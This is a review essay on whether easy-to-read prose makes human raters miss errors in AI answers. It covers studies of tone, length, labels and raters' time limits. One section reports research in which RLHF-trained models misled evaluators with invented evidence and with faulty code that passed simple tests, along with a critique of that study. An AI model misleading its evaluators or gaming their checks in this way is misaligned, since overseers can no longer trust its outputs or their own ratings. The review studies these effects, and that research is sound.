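*Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content* (Resulbegoviq, Hlebec and colleagues, 2026) reviews 23 eye-tracking studies of AI text, images and video. The studies that involved language did not show that AI text is generally easier to process. In the most direct comparison, Ilyas and colleagues had people read literary passages by human authors and by a model imitating them. In the AI passages, readers' eyes rested on each spot for less time and made longer jumps, which could mean easier reading. But they also stopped more often, and the size of the difference depended on which author the model was imitating. The study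 did not report the results of its comprehension questions, so we can't rule out that people read the AI passages more superficially.

Arabic subtitles by GPT-4o were harder to process than professional ones in a study by Abu-Rayyash and Lacruz. Viewers looked at the AI subtitles more often and for longer, and remembered less of what happened. The difference probably reflects translation quality, since a line can be grammatical and still miss a cultural reference or fit badly with the scene.

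A third study, by Cao and colleagues, compared written feedback from an AI model and from teachers. Students spent about as long on the AI feedback as on the teachers' feedback when both dealt with the same aspect of their writing. The topic of the feedback affected reading more than its source did.

The largest of these data sets for AI prose may be *EMTeC* (2024), which records the eye movements of 107 native English speakers as they read six types of text. Three language models generated the texts, using five methods of choosing words. Researchers can use the data to study which AI texts are easier to read than others, but not whether AI text is easier to read than human text, because the data set includes no human text.

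Developers can also control reading ease directly. Säuberli, Jepifanova and colleagues (*Controlling Reading Ease with Gaze-Guided Text Generation*, 2026) used a program that predicts eye movements to steer a language model towards easier or harder wording. In an eye-tracking experiment with native and non-native speakers of English, the steering changed both reading times and how difficult people thought the texts were. Most of the change came from features of individual words. Researchers could use the same method to produce AI answers that differ in measured ease and test for rater bias.

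### Headings, lists and layout

Layout also affects how easy a text is to use, separately from its wording, but the measures above mostly exclude it. Clark and colleagues, for example, measured sentences after removing much of the formatting, and Flesch scores depend only on words and sentences. An AI answer could contain dense sentences and still be easy to use because its headings show where to look.

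Headings and lists may make text easier to process. White space and short lines make it easier to perceive, and readers who learn the topic of a passage from a good heading should find its words more predictable. A rater looking for one fact can also skip the rest of the text.

A bulleted list can make reasoning harder to follow. Suppose an answer about the seasons has the bullet points "Axial tilt", "Sunlight angle" and "Day length". Each is easy to read, but the reader has to work out that the tilt causes the seasonal changes in the other two. In a paragraph, the writer would normally state that link with a word such as "because". Someone who skims the list may find the explanation clear but be unable to repeat it.

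Studies of learning materials suggest that format changes how people read. In an experiment that Resulbegoviq and colleagues describe, people read AI-generated text summaries of a video from top to bottom, but with mind map summaries they moved between the overall structure and the details. To measure how layout affects ease of processing, researchers would need to present the same sentences as plain paragraphs and under headings, then compare how quickly readers find a fact and how well they explain the connections between ideas.

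### AI poems

In an early study of poetry, researchers proposed that people prefer AI text because it is easier to process. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, showed non-experts poems by famous poets and poems ChatGPT had written in those poets' styles. Participants tended to rate the AI poems higher and were more likely to guess that a person had written them.

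Porter and Machery suggest that the AI poems appealed partly because they were simpler. The AI poems conveyed a mood or theme directly, whereas the human poems often required close reading, and non-experts may have mistaken that difficulty for a machine's incoherence. This is plausible, but the study did not vary simplicity alone. The AI poems may also have appealed because they rhymed more regularly or matched what non-experts expect of a poem. The study also does not show that ease makes AI text more believable, because poems usually make no factual claims.

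### AI text that fits the assumption

Polished AI text is most likely to be easier to process when a model edits a clumsy draft for clarity, or explains something in plain words to a reader who knows the vocabulary. It is doubtful that AI rewrites of professional journalism are easier, since they seem to take about as long to read as the originals. Compressed technical replies and weak translations are probably not easy to process, even when their grammar is correct.

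A long answer may feel easier to read from sentence to sentence but take far more effort in total. At 230 milliseconds per word, a 50-word answer takes about 12 seconds to read and a 300-word answer takes 69. Experiments on single trivia statements don't show whether raters would go by the ease of each sentence or the total effort.

To explain a rater's choice between two polished answers by fluency, researchers would need evidence that the preferred one was easier to read.

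## Do raters overlook errors in AI answers because the answers are easy to read?

Raters overlook many errors in AI answers, but little direct evidence shows that they do so because the answers are easy to read. Experiments show more clearly that people trust an answer more when it sounds confident or comes with a longer explanation. Few of the researchers measured how easy the answers were to process, and other causes better account for some of their results.

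### Factual errors that crowd workers missed

In an early experiment reported in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowd workers to mark errors in AI-written news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. The researchers then carefully checked some of the same answers themselves. The models had hidden instructions to write some answers assertively, cautiously, in simple language or in complex language. The table shows the percentage of answers that the crowd workers and the researchers each marked as containing a factual error, excluding answers in which the model refused to help.

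| Hidden instruction | Crowd workers | Researchers | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 16.1 |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 5.4 |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 22.3 |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 19.9 |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 14.3 |

(Some gaps differ slightly from the rounded percentages.)

The workers marked fewer errors than the researchers did in every kind of answer. The workers marked errors most often in the cautious answers, where the researchers found the fewest. In the assertive answers, the workers marked less than a tenth as many errors as the researchers did.

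The experiment did not keep the facts the same across tones, because cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers' percentages also appear to come from only 48 to 60 answers of each kind, so 12.5% would be 6 answers out of 48 and 24.6% would be 14 out of 57. That difference could be due to chance. The overall gap between workers and researchers is much more certain than the exact effect of tone.

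### Longer explanations and stated certainty

A better test would keep the answer the same and change only how the model explains it. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, nearly did this. In their second experiment, 179 people estimated the probability that AI answers to multiple-choice and trivia questions were correct. Each answer came with one of nine types of explanation, combining three lengths with three levels of certainty. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest responses had about nine words and gave no reasons, as in "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]."

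People were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with none. The data were 25 times more likely if long and short explanations affected confidence differently than if they affected it equally. For short explanations compared with none, the ratio was over 100.

Longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this with the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer receives a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5. The average was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the data were about four times more likely if length made no difference than if it did. Longer explanations therefore made both right and wrong answers seem more accurate, much as repetition makes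 both true and false statements seem truer.

Ease of reading does not obviously explain this. A 115-word explanation takes more than three times as long to read as a 34-word one, so if total effort matters, the longer explanation should seem less accurate. An explanation might still make the answer itself easier to grasp, as a related photograph may do for a trivia claim, but Steyvers and colleagues did not measure ease of processing.

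The level of certainty expressed in the response also had a strong effect. People were less confident in an answer when the wording was "somewhat sure" rather than "sure", and less confident still when it was "not sure". The shortest responses differ by only a word or two across these levels and are about equally easy to read, so ease of reading probably doesn't explain the effect.

Trusting a confident tone is sometimes reasonable. When Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases in which the stated certainty matched the model's internal confidence, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A confident tone misleads raters when wrong answers are worded as confidently as right ones.

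The nine explanations also differed in content. In a question about two carts that collide and stick together, one uncertain explanation suggested that the carts might not move in the same direction. A reader could lose confidence because of that argument as well as the hesitant wording. The experiment shows that an explanation's style can raise or lower trust in the same answer, but it does not fully separate style from the reasons given.

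### Models trained to win approval

If raters reward answers that sound right, training on their ratings could make a model's mistakes more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Evaluators then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the second, a model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it worked.

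The table shows how training changed the evaluators' verdicts. "Wrong answers accepted" is the percentage of incorrect answers or programs that they judged correct.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training | Change in overall acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Stories, reward model of general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |
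| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy. Evaluators spent at least as long on the trained models' answers as on those from before training, so laziness does not explain their mistakes. They also had a reason to be careful, because correct verdicts paid more. On the story task, for example, a correct verdict earned $3 and a wrong one $1.50.

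The increase is larger than the usual effect of one repetition. On a bell curve, a rise from 41% to 65% is a shift of about 0.62 standard deviations, compared with 0.39 for the typical rise from 50% to 65% for repeated trivia. The tasks are very different, but if ease of reading caused the whole increase, its effect would have to be unusually large here.

Before training, the model's arguments about the stories sometimes switched from one answer to the other or gave irrelevant evidence. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer because the "statement and statistics" supported it. Consistent arguments are probably easier to follow, which may have helped persuade evaluators, but they also give readers what look like better reasons to agree.

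Evaluators seem to have missed errors in the programs because the code was hard to read, which is evidence against a simple fluency explanation. The trained model's incorrect programs were less readable, with more tangled logic and fewer parts that evaluators could check separately. According to Wen and colleagues, evaluators who could not follow the code relied on a few simple tests, which the faulty programs often passed.

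In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems with the training. The model received only the beginning of each story, which in about 86% to 88% of cases was too little to determine the answer. The reward model was not given the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check whether it was true.

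Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the three cases, stories with a general reward model. They gave both models the full story, used a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They also point out that a strict length limit may have encouraged the programming model to write dense code.

This criticism casts doubt on the claim that ordinary training makes models more misleading. It matters less for why people miss errors, because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation. In the original experiment, people accepted the trained models' wrong answers more often, whatever made those answers convincing.

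### General impressions, checking and instructions

Apart from tone and length, raters may also overlook errors because they have a good general impression of an answer, rather than because it is easy to read. Hosking and colleagues found evidence that a bad impression has the opposite effect. They sometimes showed workers an answer that a model had written for a different request. Workers rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it more often as factually wrong and self-contradictory. The instructions had told them to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request.

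The misplaced answers came from the same models as the others and were probably just as polished, so polish is unlikely to explain their lower marks. But an answer on an unexpected topic may be harder to follow, so the experiment cannot completely rule out ease of reading as a cause.

Checking also takes time that raters may not have. Hosking and colleagues told workers to use Wikipedia or Google to check facts and paid them £0.60 for each pair of answers. They report median pay of over £13 an hour, which implies that a typical pair took less than 2 minutes and 46 seconds. In that time, a worker had to read the request, which could include a whole news article, read two answers and check each for several kinds of error.

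The evaluators in the story experiment by Wen and colleagues also had too little time to check what they were rating. A story of 5,000 tokens has roughly 3,750 words and would take about 14 minutes to read at 230 milliseconds per word. In three minutes, they could read about a fifth of it. Lack of time explains why raters rely on impressions, but not which ones. A rater who can't verify an answer in the time available could go by how easy it is to read, its tone, its length or the quality of its argument.

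Instructions may also affect how much raters penalize errors. Hosking and colleagues asked one group to rate overall quality by their own criteria, and factual errors lowered these ratings much less than refusals to answer did. When another group checked for specific errors before giving an overall rating, their ratings followed the errors more closely, so drawing attention to errors evidently changes how people rate answers. But workers asked directly about factual errors still missed most of them, so vague instructions cannot fully explain why raters overlook errors.

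Several of these explanations can be true at once. Hosking and colleagues describe research by Kabir and colleagues in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to programming questions over human answers 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. Kabir and colleagues attributed the preference to a wordy, chatty style. Such a style could suggest effort, create a good impression and make errors harder to find.

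### Predictions that could separate the explanations

Three tests would help separate ease of reading from other explanations. Researchers could write two versions of an answer with the same length, tone and facts but make one easier to read. They could measure reading time. They could also give readers another reason for the ease, such as a typeface designed for quick reading, since people often discount ease when they notice an irrelevant source of it.

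| Explanation | Same length, tone and facts | Reading time | Another reason for the ease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of processing | Raters miss more errors in the easier version | Answers seem more accurate when people read them faster | The difference shrinks |
| Confident tone | No difference | Confident answers seem more accurate at any reading speed | No change |
| Length taken as effort or information | No difference | Longer answers seem more accurate although they take longer to read | No change |
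| General good impression | A difference if raters like the easier version more | Accuracy scores follow liking more closely than speed | No change, unless ease caused the good impression |
| Cost of checking | No difference if the errors are equally hard to check | Raters find more errors when they have more time to check, whatever their reading speed | No change |
| Instructions that reward style | Higher overall scores for the easier version, but equal accuracy scores | Speed may be linked to overall scores, but not to accuracy scores | Little change unless the instructions change too |

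The first test is difficult because rewording a sentence can change how confident it sounds, so researchers need to check the tone of both versions. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) describes one way to do this. Participants saw a human-written scientific finding beside a language model's version of the same claim, without knowing that a model had written one of them, and chose which communicated it more confidently. The AI version may sound less sure than the human one. In *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations*, AI articles about COVID-19 expressed somewhat less certainty than human ones.

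Reading time can show how much of polish's effect on accuracy scores comes from making answers easier to read. Suppose polish raises scores by 0.30 of a point and lets people read each word 10 milliseconds faster, but among equally polished answers, those read 10 milliseconds per word faster score only 0.02 higher. Reading speed would then account for 0.02 of the 0.30, and something else would have to explain the other 0.28.

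That calculation can mislead if something other than ease affects reading speed. For example, a trusting rater may skim, in which case trust causes the speed rather than resulting from it. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a pattern that fits either explanation. When the AI answer came without an explanation or sources, people agreed with 78.2% of incorrect answers and 67.2% of correct ones, and they spent less time on the incorrect ones (about 53 seconds versus 63).

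The incorrect answers may have been easier to process, or people may have found them plausible and stopped looking. The researchers had also chosen questions that most people got wrong in a pilot study, so the wrong answers often matched what people already believed. Their result does not mean that false AI answers are generally more convincing.

Time spent is also a poor measure of careful checking. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) reports a correlation of only 0.10 between time and accuracy overall. The correlation was −0.54 when people received an AI explanation, so those who took longer tended to be less accurate, perhaps because harder claims took more time. Eye tracking would help because it can separate the first reading of a sentence from later attempts to check it.

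The third test depends on how researchers explain to raters why the answers are easy to read. If they say that software has corrected the grammar in every answer, raters may stop treating polish as evidence that the author is competent. The accuracy scores they give would then change even if ease of reading had never influenced them. Attributing the ease to the typeface avoids this problem because raters can still judge the author by the grammar.

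### The "Fluency Trap"

*Eroding the Truth-Default* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) uses the term "Fluency Trap" for people's tendency to judge where a text came from by cues such as detail and fluency, without checking its source. The researchers collected 918 ratings from 154 people, who read short news texts by people or AI models and rated how likely each text was to be machine-written and whether the news seemed real or fake.

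Participants tended to think humans had written GPT-4's texts. On a scale from 0 (definitely human) to 1 (definitely machine), these texts averaged 0.20, while those of the other six models averaged between 0.44 and 0.58. This is the evidence offered that fluent AI text misleads people, but a text can seem human without seeming true. On average, participants rated human-written and AI-written news about equally legitimate.

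Loth and colleagues did not measure ease of reading. Their diagram of possible causes includes sentence-length variation, variety of vocabulary and grammatical errors, but they did not calculate any of these for the texts. They recorded response times, but used them to describe different styles of judging, not to estimate ease of reading. GPT-4o's score of 0.47 also raises doubts about their explanation. GPT-4o is a later model from the same company and presumably writes about as smoothly as GPT-4, so something else probably made GPT-4's texts seem more human.

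The study was observational, and Loth and colleagues present its causal claims as hypotheses. They recommend experiments that change features of a text while keeping its content the same.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, asked 81 people to rate short academic summaries from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). Some of the summaries were false, including one about an invented Chinese dynasty. When the summaries had no label, the false ones averaged 6.28 and the true ones 5.78, but the difference was not significant.

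People evidently couldn't tell which summaries were false, but the study does not show that smooth prose was the reason. Zhang and colleagues made all the summaries equally polished and recruited people without expert knowledge of the topics, who might not have recognised the invented dynasty in clumsy prose either. Testing the effect of fluency would require clumsy versions of the same summaries.

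Some participants' comments suggest that style mattered. One said that the texts were "believable and well written", and another judged accuracy partly by how the text "flowed". The ease of reading may have influenced them, or they may have deliberately reasoned that good writers tend to be reliable. People may also be unaware of their real reasons, as the students who denied that rhyme affected their judgements seem to have been.

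The results are more informative about the effort of checking. When a panel beside the text showed how many of its claims had been verified, true summaries averaged 8.08 and false ones 3.93. The prose was just as polished as before, so people could set aside whatever impression it gave once they had easy access to evidence. The exact size of the improvement is uncertain because the conditions used different topics. For example, the only false summary with a panel was about matcha tea.

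The panel was also always right, because the researchers set its contents by hand. When they tested an automatic version on 200 model answers, it separated correct answers from false ones hardly better than chance, with an AUC of 0.535. Developers therefore cannot yet expect the same benefit from the automatic version.

A "Made with AI" label could lower ratings because readers attribute the ease of reading to a machine and discount it, or because they distrust AI in general. With the label, false summaries averaged 5.04 and true ones 6.70. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments by Altay and Gilardi in which AI labels made headlines seem less accurate even when the headlines were true or human-written. A lower rating under such a label is therefore weak evidence that readers discounted the ease of reading.

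### Studies that measured ease

Some studies asked readers more directly about ease of reading, but did not also test whether they could spot factual errors. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants compared human-written and AI-written texts and picked the human text as easier to read in only about 30% of pairs. They also tended to assume that the easier text was the human one, which led them to misjudge authorship.

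Participants who received feedback partly unlearned this assumption, much as feedback changed whether people took clear print as a sign of truth in the earlier experiments. The result shows that when readers judge AI text, they use how easy they say it is to read, but these participants were judging who wrote the text, not whether it was accurate.

The table compares what the main studies measured. A measure can be related to ease without measuring the reader's experience of it.

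| Study | Measure related to ease | What people judged |
|---|---|---|
| Hosking and colleagues | Ratings of complexity and a readability formula | Factual and other errors; overall quality |
| Steyvers and colleagues | None | Chance that an answer was correct |
| Wen and colleagues | Time spent; complexity of programs | Whether an answer or program was correct |
| *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* | Time on the task | The correct answer, with an AI answer to consult |
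| *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* | Choice of the easier text | Authorship |
| Miletić and Falk | Ratings of clarity | Trustworthiness and other qualities |
| Loth and colleagues | Response time, not analysed as ease | Authorship; whether news was real |
| Zhang and colleagues | None | Truth |

The pilot study by Miletić and Falk comes closest to testing whether ease of reading makes AI text more credible. Its experts tended to find AI revisions clearer but not significantly more trustworthy. However, Miletić and Falk defined trustworthiness as presenting arguments clearly, reliably and credibly, so this measure partly overlaps with clarity. The experts also compared whole passages and were not looking for errors.

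*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) measured the perplexity of people's questions, not of the answers. Perplexity is a measure of unpredictability based on average surprisal. Trust was slightly lower when the question was less predictable, but the correlation was only −0.06, which would account for less than half a percent of the variation in trust. This result reveals little about how easy the answers were to read, and people may have had good reason to trust answers to unusual questions less.

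Ease of reading may also become less useful for explaining ratings as models improve. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026), which applies processing fluency to AI translation, notes that smoothness may be a weaker sign of quality when nearly all outputs read smoothly. The same could be true of AI answers in general.

### Preference for complex answers

Hosking and colleagues found that answers one group rated as more complex tended to receive higher quality ratings from another group (a correlation of 0.53). This is the opposite of what we would expect if people simply trusted whatever was easiest to read. Workers were also somewhat less likely to mark errors in answers with higher complexity ratings.

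Complexity may not have caused this preference. People tended to rate complex answers as more assertive, and assertiveness had a stronger correlation with quality (0.68). Complex answers may also contain more information or come from better models, which readers could reasonably value even if the answers took more effort to read.

The error counts are harder to interpret. The gap between researchers and workers was 19.9 percentage points for answers in simple language and 14.3 for those in complex language, a difference in the direction processing fluency predicts. But the researchers also found more errors in the simple answers, so there were more for the workers to miss. The workers marked 20% as many errors as the researchers did in simple answers and 24% as many in complex ones. The researchers checked only about 60 answers of each kind, so that difference is too small to be meaningful.

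By the same calculation, workers marked 57% as many errors as the researchers did in cautious answers and 9% as many in assertive ones. These percentages only approximate detection rates, because workers may have marked some answers that the researchers considered correct. The experiment therefore supports tone much more strongly than simplicity as a reason for missed errors.

A more careful fluency explanation could still account for a preference for complex answers. Readers might find a technical answer easier than they expected, or its clear structure might make up for its difficult words. To test this, researchers would have to measure how easy readers find each answer. Otherwise, they could explain a preference for simple answers by ease and a preference for complex answers by unexpected ease, and no result would count against the theory.

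## What else differs between a truth experiment and evaluation work?

Raters read longer texts than participants in truth experiments do, can sometimes look claims up, and usually know that an AI model wrote the answers. Some of these differences should weaken the effect of processing ease on accuracy ratings, and others should strengthen it. The direction of each difference's influence is often clearer than its size, because much of the evidence comes from people who were not rating AI answers for a developer.

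### Answers with many claims

In a typical truth experiment, people judge one sentence on a subject they know little about. An AI answer can contain dozens of claims, and a rater probably knows something about a few of them. Raters can use that knowledge as well as how easy the answer is to read, which should weaken the effect of ease on their ratings.

Knowing a few facts about a subject doesn't help a rater much in catching a particular error. Suppose a rater knows a tenth of the facts in a subject and reads an answer with 20 claims. The chance that the rater can check at least one claim from memory is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. But if only one claim is false, the chance that the rater knows the fact needed to catch it is still 10%. A rater who recognises two true claims may also trust the other 18 more.

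Length could also make a small bias more consistent. In an earlier example, ease raised each rating by 0.2 of a point, and one person's ratings of different statements had a variance of 1.8. Suppose a similar rater compares two answers that make different claims, and judges each answer by the average plausibility of its n claims. The easier answer then wins with probability

P(easier answer wins) = Φ(0.2 / √(2 × 1.8 / n))

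This is 54% when each answer makes one claim and 68% when each makes 20, because averaging removes much of the random variation but none of the bias. Raters may not average like this, since one glaring error can outweigh many plausible claims. In *Plausibility as Failure*, evaluators gave different explanations even when their scores were unanimous, so identical scores can come from different ways of judging.

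Many sentences in an answer are also unlike trivia statements. Ye and colleagues note that repetition did not reliably make either extremely implausible statements or headlines phrased as questions seem truer. Advice, caveats and follow-up questions are often neither true nor false, so ease of reading might make a rater like them more but can hardly make the rater believe them.

### Time limits and checking

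Raters who look up a claim don't have to rely on how plausible it feels, so checking should weaken the effect of processing fluency. How much they can check depends on how much time they have.

Researchers sometimes record how long ratings take. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) reports times for choosing between two summaries, and *Help Me Write a Story* (2025) reports times for assessing feedback on a piece of fiction. Both tasks were fairly short. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), people compared pairs of stories on six qualities. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023) describes a task that included checking an answer's citations, and in *How Much Annotation is Needed to Compare Summarization Models?* (2024), proofreaders ranked three summaries for each of 100 articles.

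| Task | Time per item |
|---|---|
| Choosing between two summaries | 61.5 seconds on average |
| Assessing feedback on a story | 82 seconds (median) |
| Comparing two stories of about 500 words each | 108 to 418 seconds (medians for different raters) |
| Rating an answer and checking its citations | About 4 minutes on average |
| Reading an article and ranking three summaries | 6 to 8 minutes, by the proofreaders' own estimates |

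At 230 milliseconds per word, two 500-word stories take 230 seconds to read. The fastest rater's median time was less than half that, so this person either read very quickly or skimmed. Someone who skims can base a rating on little more than a general impression.

Commercial raters may have tight deadlines. Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, reposts an investigation by the journalist Varsha Bansal, who interviewed ten current and former raters of Google's AI products. One said her time limit per task fell from 30 minutes to 15. In that time she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words per response. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* repeats a Bloomberg report of deadlines as short as three minutes. These figures come from individual accounts rather than averages. In a survey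 by the American trade union CWA, more than half of the workers who were given an estimated time for each task said it was often too short for accurate work.

Paid raters' instructions do not always require them to look claims up, and how often they do so is unclear. Fortune (2023) quotes Google guidelines telling raters that they did not need to "perform a rigorous fact check" when judging helpfulness. In one example, an answer about Michael Jackson dated the film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988, and the guidelines called the error minor. According to Popular Science, raters could in some cases rely on what they already knew or on a quick web search.

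Checking claims thoroughly is expensive. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) estimates that verifying one claim in a model's answer from scratch costs about $7.50, so an answer with 20 claims would cost $150. At $16 an hour, the starting wage that Bansal reports for Google's general raters, $7.50 pays for 28 minutes of work. Checking whether a cited page supports a claim is cheaper. The researchers who studied citations paid raters $1.00 per answer with citations and $0.38 per answer without, based on $15 an hour, which implies four minutes with the citation check and about a minute and a half without it.

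More time helps only if raters use it to check claims. In Ye and colleagues' analysis, the effect of repetition did not differ significantly between people who had five seconds or less to judge each statement (g = 0.42) and people who set their own pace (g = 0.37). Those participants generally couldn't look anything up, so extra time gave them no new evidence. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites research in which people evaluating summaries missed over half of the critical errors even though they had no time limit.

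Company rules can make raters more like participants in a trivia experiment. According to Bansal, Google told contractors in December 2024 to stop skipping questions outside their expertise, and to rate the parts they understood and add a note. One rater with no knowledge of astrophysics had to check an answer about it.

Bansal's interviewees also described meetings in which raters who disagreed had to settle on a common rating. A rater who had found an error could use the meeting to correct the other. But one worker said the more domineering rater got their way, in which case the two ratings contain no more information than one. Google told the Guardian that the ratings help it measure its systems but do not directly affect its models, so a bias in the ratings would distort evaluation rather than training.

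### Long sessions

If ease is relative, any extra credit that raters give polished answers should shrink as the raters get used to polish. Fatigue could have the opposite effect, because tired raters may check less and rely more on impressions.

The only evidence here about long sessions is indirect. The raters in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* each compared 60 pairs of stories, about 60,000 words in total, at a steady pace. Neither fatigue nor familiarity with the prose noticeably sped them up. But a steady pace does not show that they judged the last pair by the same standard as the first. A developer could test this by mixing pairs that differ only in polish into a long job and comparing raters' choices at the beginning and the end.

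### Repetition within rating work

A rater who reads each answer only once may still see the same claim several times. Different answers to one question can make the same claim, a closing summary can repeat it, or the rater may have already heard it as a popular myth.

Suppose a rater reads five answers about the seasons. Four say that the Earth is closest to the Sun in July, and one gives the correct date. Repetition makes the false claim more familiar, which should make it seem truer even if all five answers are equally well written. The rater may also take the agreement as evidence. That would be reasonable if four independent experts agreed, but four answers from one model can all repeat the same mistake.

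Judging accuracy from the first answer onwards should largely protect a rater from the illusory truth effect for the rest of the day, but a rater who scores only overall helpfulness may be more susceptible. Ye and colleagues also found a larger effect when participants first saw each statement for more than five seconds (g = 0.48) than for five seconds or less (g = 0.39), though the difference was not significant in one of their checks. If the difference is real, raters who spend minutes on an answer could be more inclined to believe its claims when they see them again.

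A closing summary typically repeats a claim once, within minutes. One repetition is enough to make a trivia statement seem truer. *Helpful or Harmful?* (Koch and Zerback, 2013) found that heavy repetition can make readers suspicious. But raters expect a summary to restate the main points, so a single restatement probably does not make them suspicious.

Myths have been repeated the most, often over many years. A rater who has heard since school that summer comes when the Earth is nearest the Sun may find that claim easier to accept than an unfamiliar explanation about the tilt of the axis. This familiarity favours the claim however well or badly it is written, so it could bias a reward model towards common misconceptions without biasing it towards polish.

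These predictions come from experiments with trivia and persuasive texts, not AI answers. Different AI answers normally word the same claim differently, but Henderson and colleagues found that 82% of studies repeated statements word for word and only 4% changed the wording while keeping the meaning. To test the predictions directly, researchers could vary how many answers in a set contain the same false claim, then ask raters whether they believe it. They would also need to vary the wording and order of the answers.

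In a pairwise comparison, repetition matters when the rater has seen a claim before and only one of the answers contains it. A claim that appears in both answers cannot make either one win.

### Countries and languages

Psychologists have studied the illusory truth effect almost entirely in Western countries. Ye and colleagues count 49 studies from Europe and 47 from North America, but only three from Oceania and one each from Asia and South America. In the earlier map by Henderson and colleagues, more than half of the studies used students, and all the published ones came from institutions in 12 Western countries. Henderson and colleagues searched only in English, so they may have missed research from elsewhere.

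Many raters are unlike the Western students in this research. The Google contractors in Bansal's report were mostly in the United States, and many had been teachers, but AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a data worker in India who compared pairs of answers. Culture could affect how much people rely on ease and what they count as good writing, but we can't tell in which direction from studies of Western students.

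Reading in a second language could strengthen or weaken the effect of polish. Long words and complicated sentences are harder for readers with a smaller vocabulary, so a plainly written answer may have a greater advantage with them. But they may also miss unnatural phrases that a native speaker would mark down.

Repetition makes statements seem truer to people using a second language, and some experiments have found the effect as strong as in their first. Two experiments in *Foreign language reduces the longevity of the repetition-based truth effect* (Nadarevic, Plier and colleagues, 2018) suggest that it wears off sooner in a second language. Neither finding shows how second-language raters respond to well-written prose they have not seen before.

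### AI labels

People often rate a text lower when they think an AI model wrote it. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2025) showed online workers pairs of texts, one by a person and one by a model. Depending on the task, the workers chose the more readable paragraph, the clearer and more relevant summary, or the more persuasive argument. Some pairs had no labels, some had correct labels, and some had the "Human Generated" and "AI Generated" labels swapped. The table shows how often workers chose the text a person had really written.

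| Task | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% |
| Summaries | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% |
| Persuasion | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% |

Workers slightly preferred the AI texts when there were no labels, but when there were, they mostly chose whichever text was labelled as human. The paper's reported preference of "over 30%" is a relative increase. On the readability task, for example, a rise from 48.8% to 64.8% is 16 percentage points, or about 33% of the original figure.

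Expressed as a reward model score, the human label added about 0.69 on the readability task. This is half the difference between the score gaps implied by correct and swapped labels, ln(0.648 / 0.352) and ln(0.316 / 0.684). It is larger than the 0.42 in the earlier repetition example, although the workers were not judging truth.

Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that workers could not tell human and AI texts apart holds for two of the tasks, where about half of the guesses were wrong. For summaries, only 43.1% were wrong, which is somewhat better than chance. Each worker rated at most three pairs per experiment, so the results show first reactions rather than those of someone who rates AI text all day.

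A label can also change how critically people read. In *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026), 505 people rated the logic of 32 news comments, half of which contained a fallacy such as a hasty generalisation. Everyone read the same comments, but the author label differed between groups. On a five-point scale, fallacious comments averaged 3.35 with a human label, 2.53 with an AI label and 2.40 with no label. Sound comments received similar ratings whatever the label.

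The AI label did not make people more critical than no label did, but the human label made them more lenient. People who saw the human label, or a label saying that a human had written with AI assistance, also finished about three minutes sooner. Raters who know that a model wrote an answer may judge it much as they would an unlabelled text. However, Nahar and colleagues had explained fallacies to their participants beforehand, and spotting a fallacy does not require outside facts, so factual errors might produce a different pattern.

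The penalty for AI authorship is hard to remove in creative writing. *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes 16 experiments by Raj, Berg and Seamans with 27,491 participants. People rated the same text lower when they believed AI had written it, even when they were told to judge coherence and logic. Saying that a person had used AI as a tool did not reduce the penalty, whereas in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues a similar label had almost the same effect as a label naming a human author. Perhaps people value a story partly because it expresses someone's experience, and so mind AI assistance more in a story than in a comment on the news.

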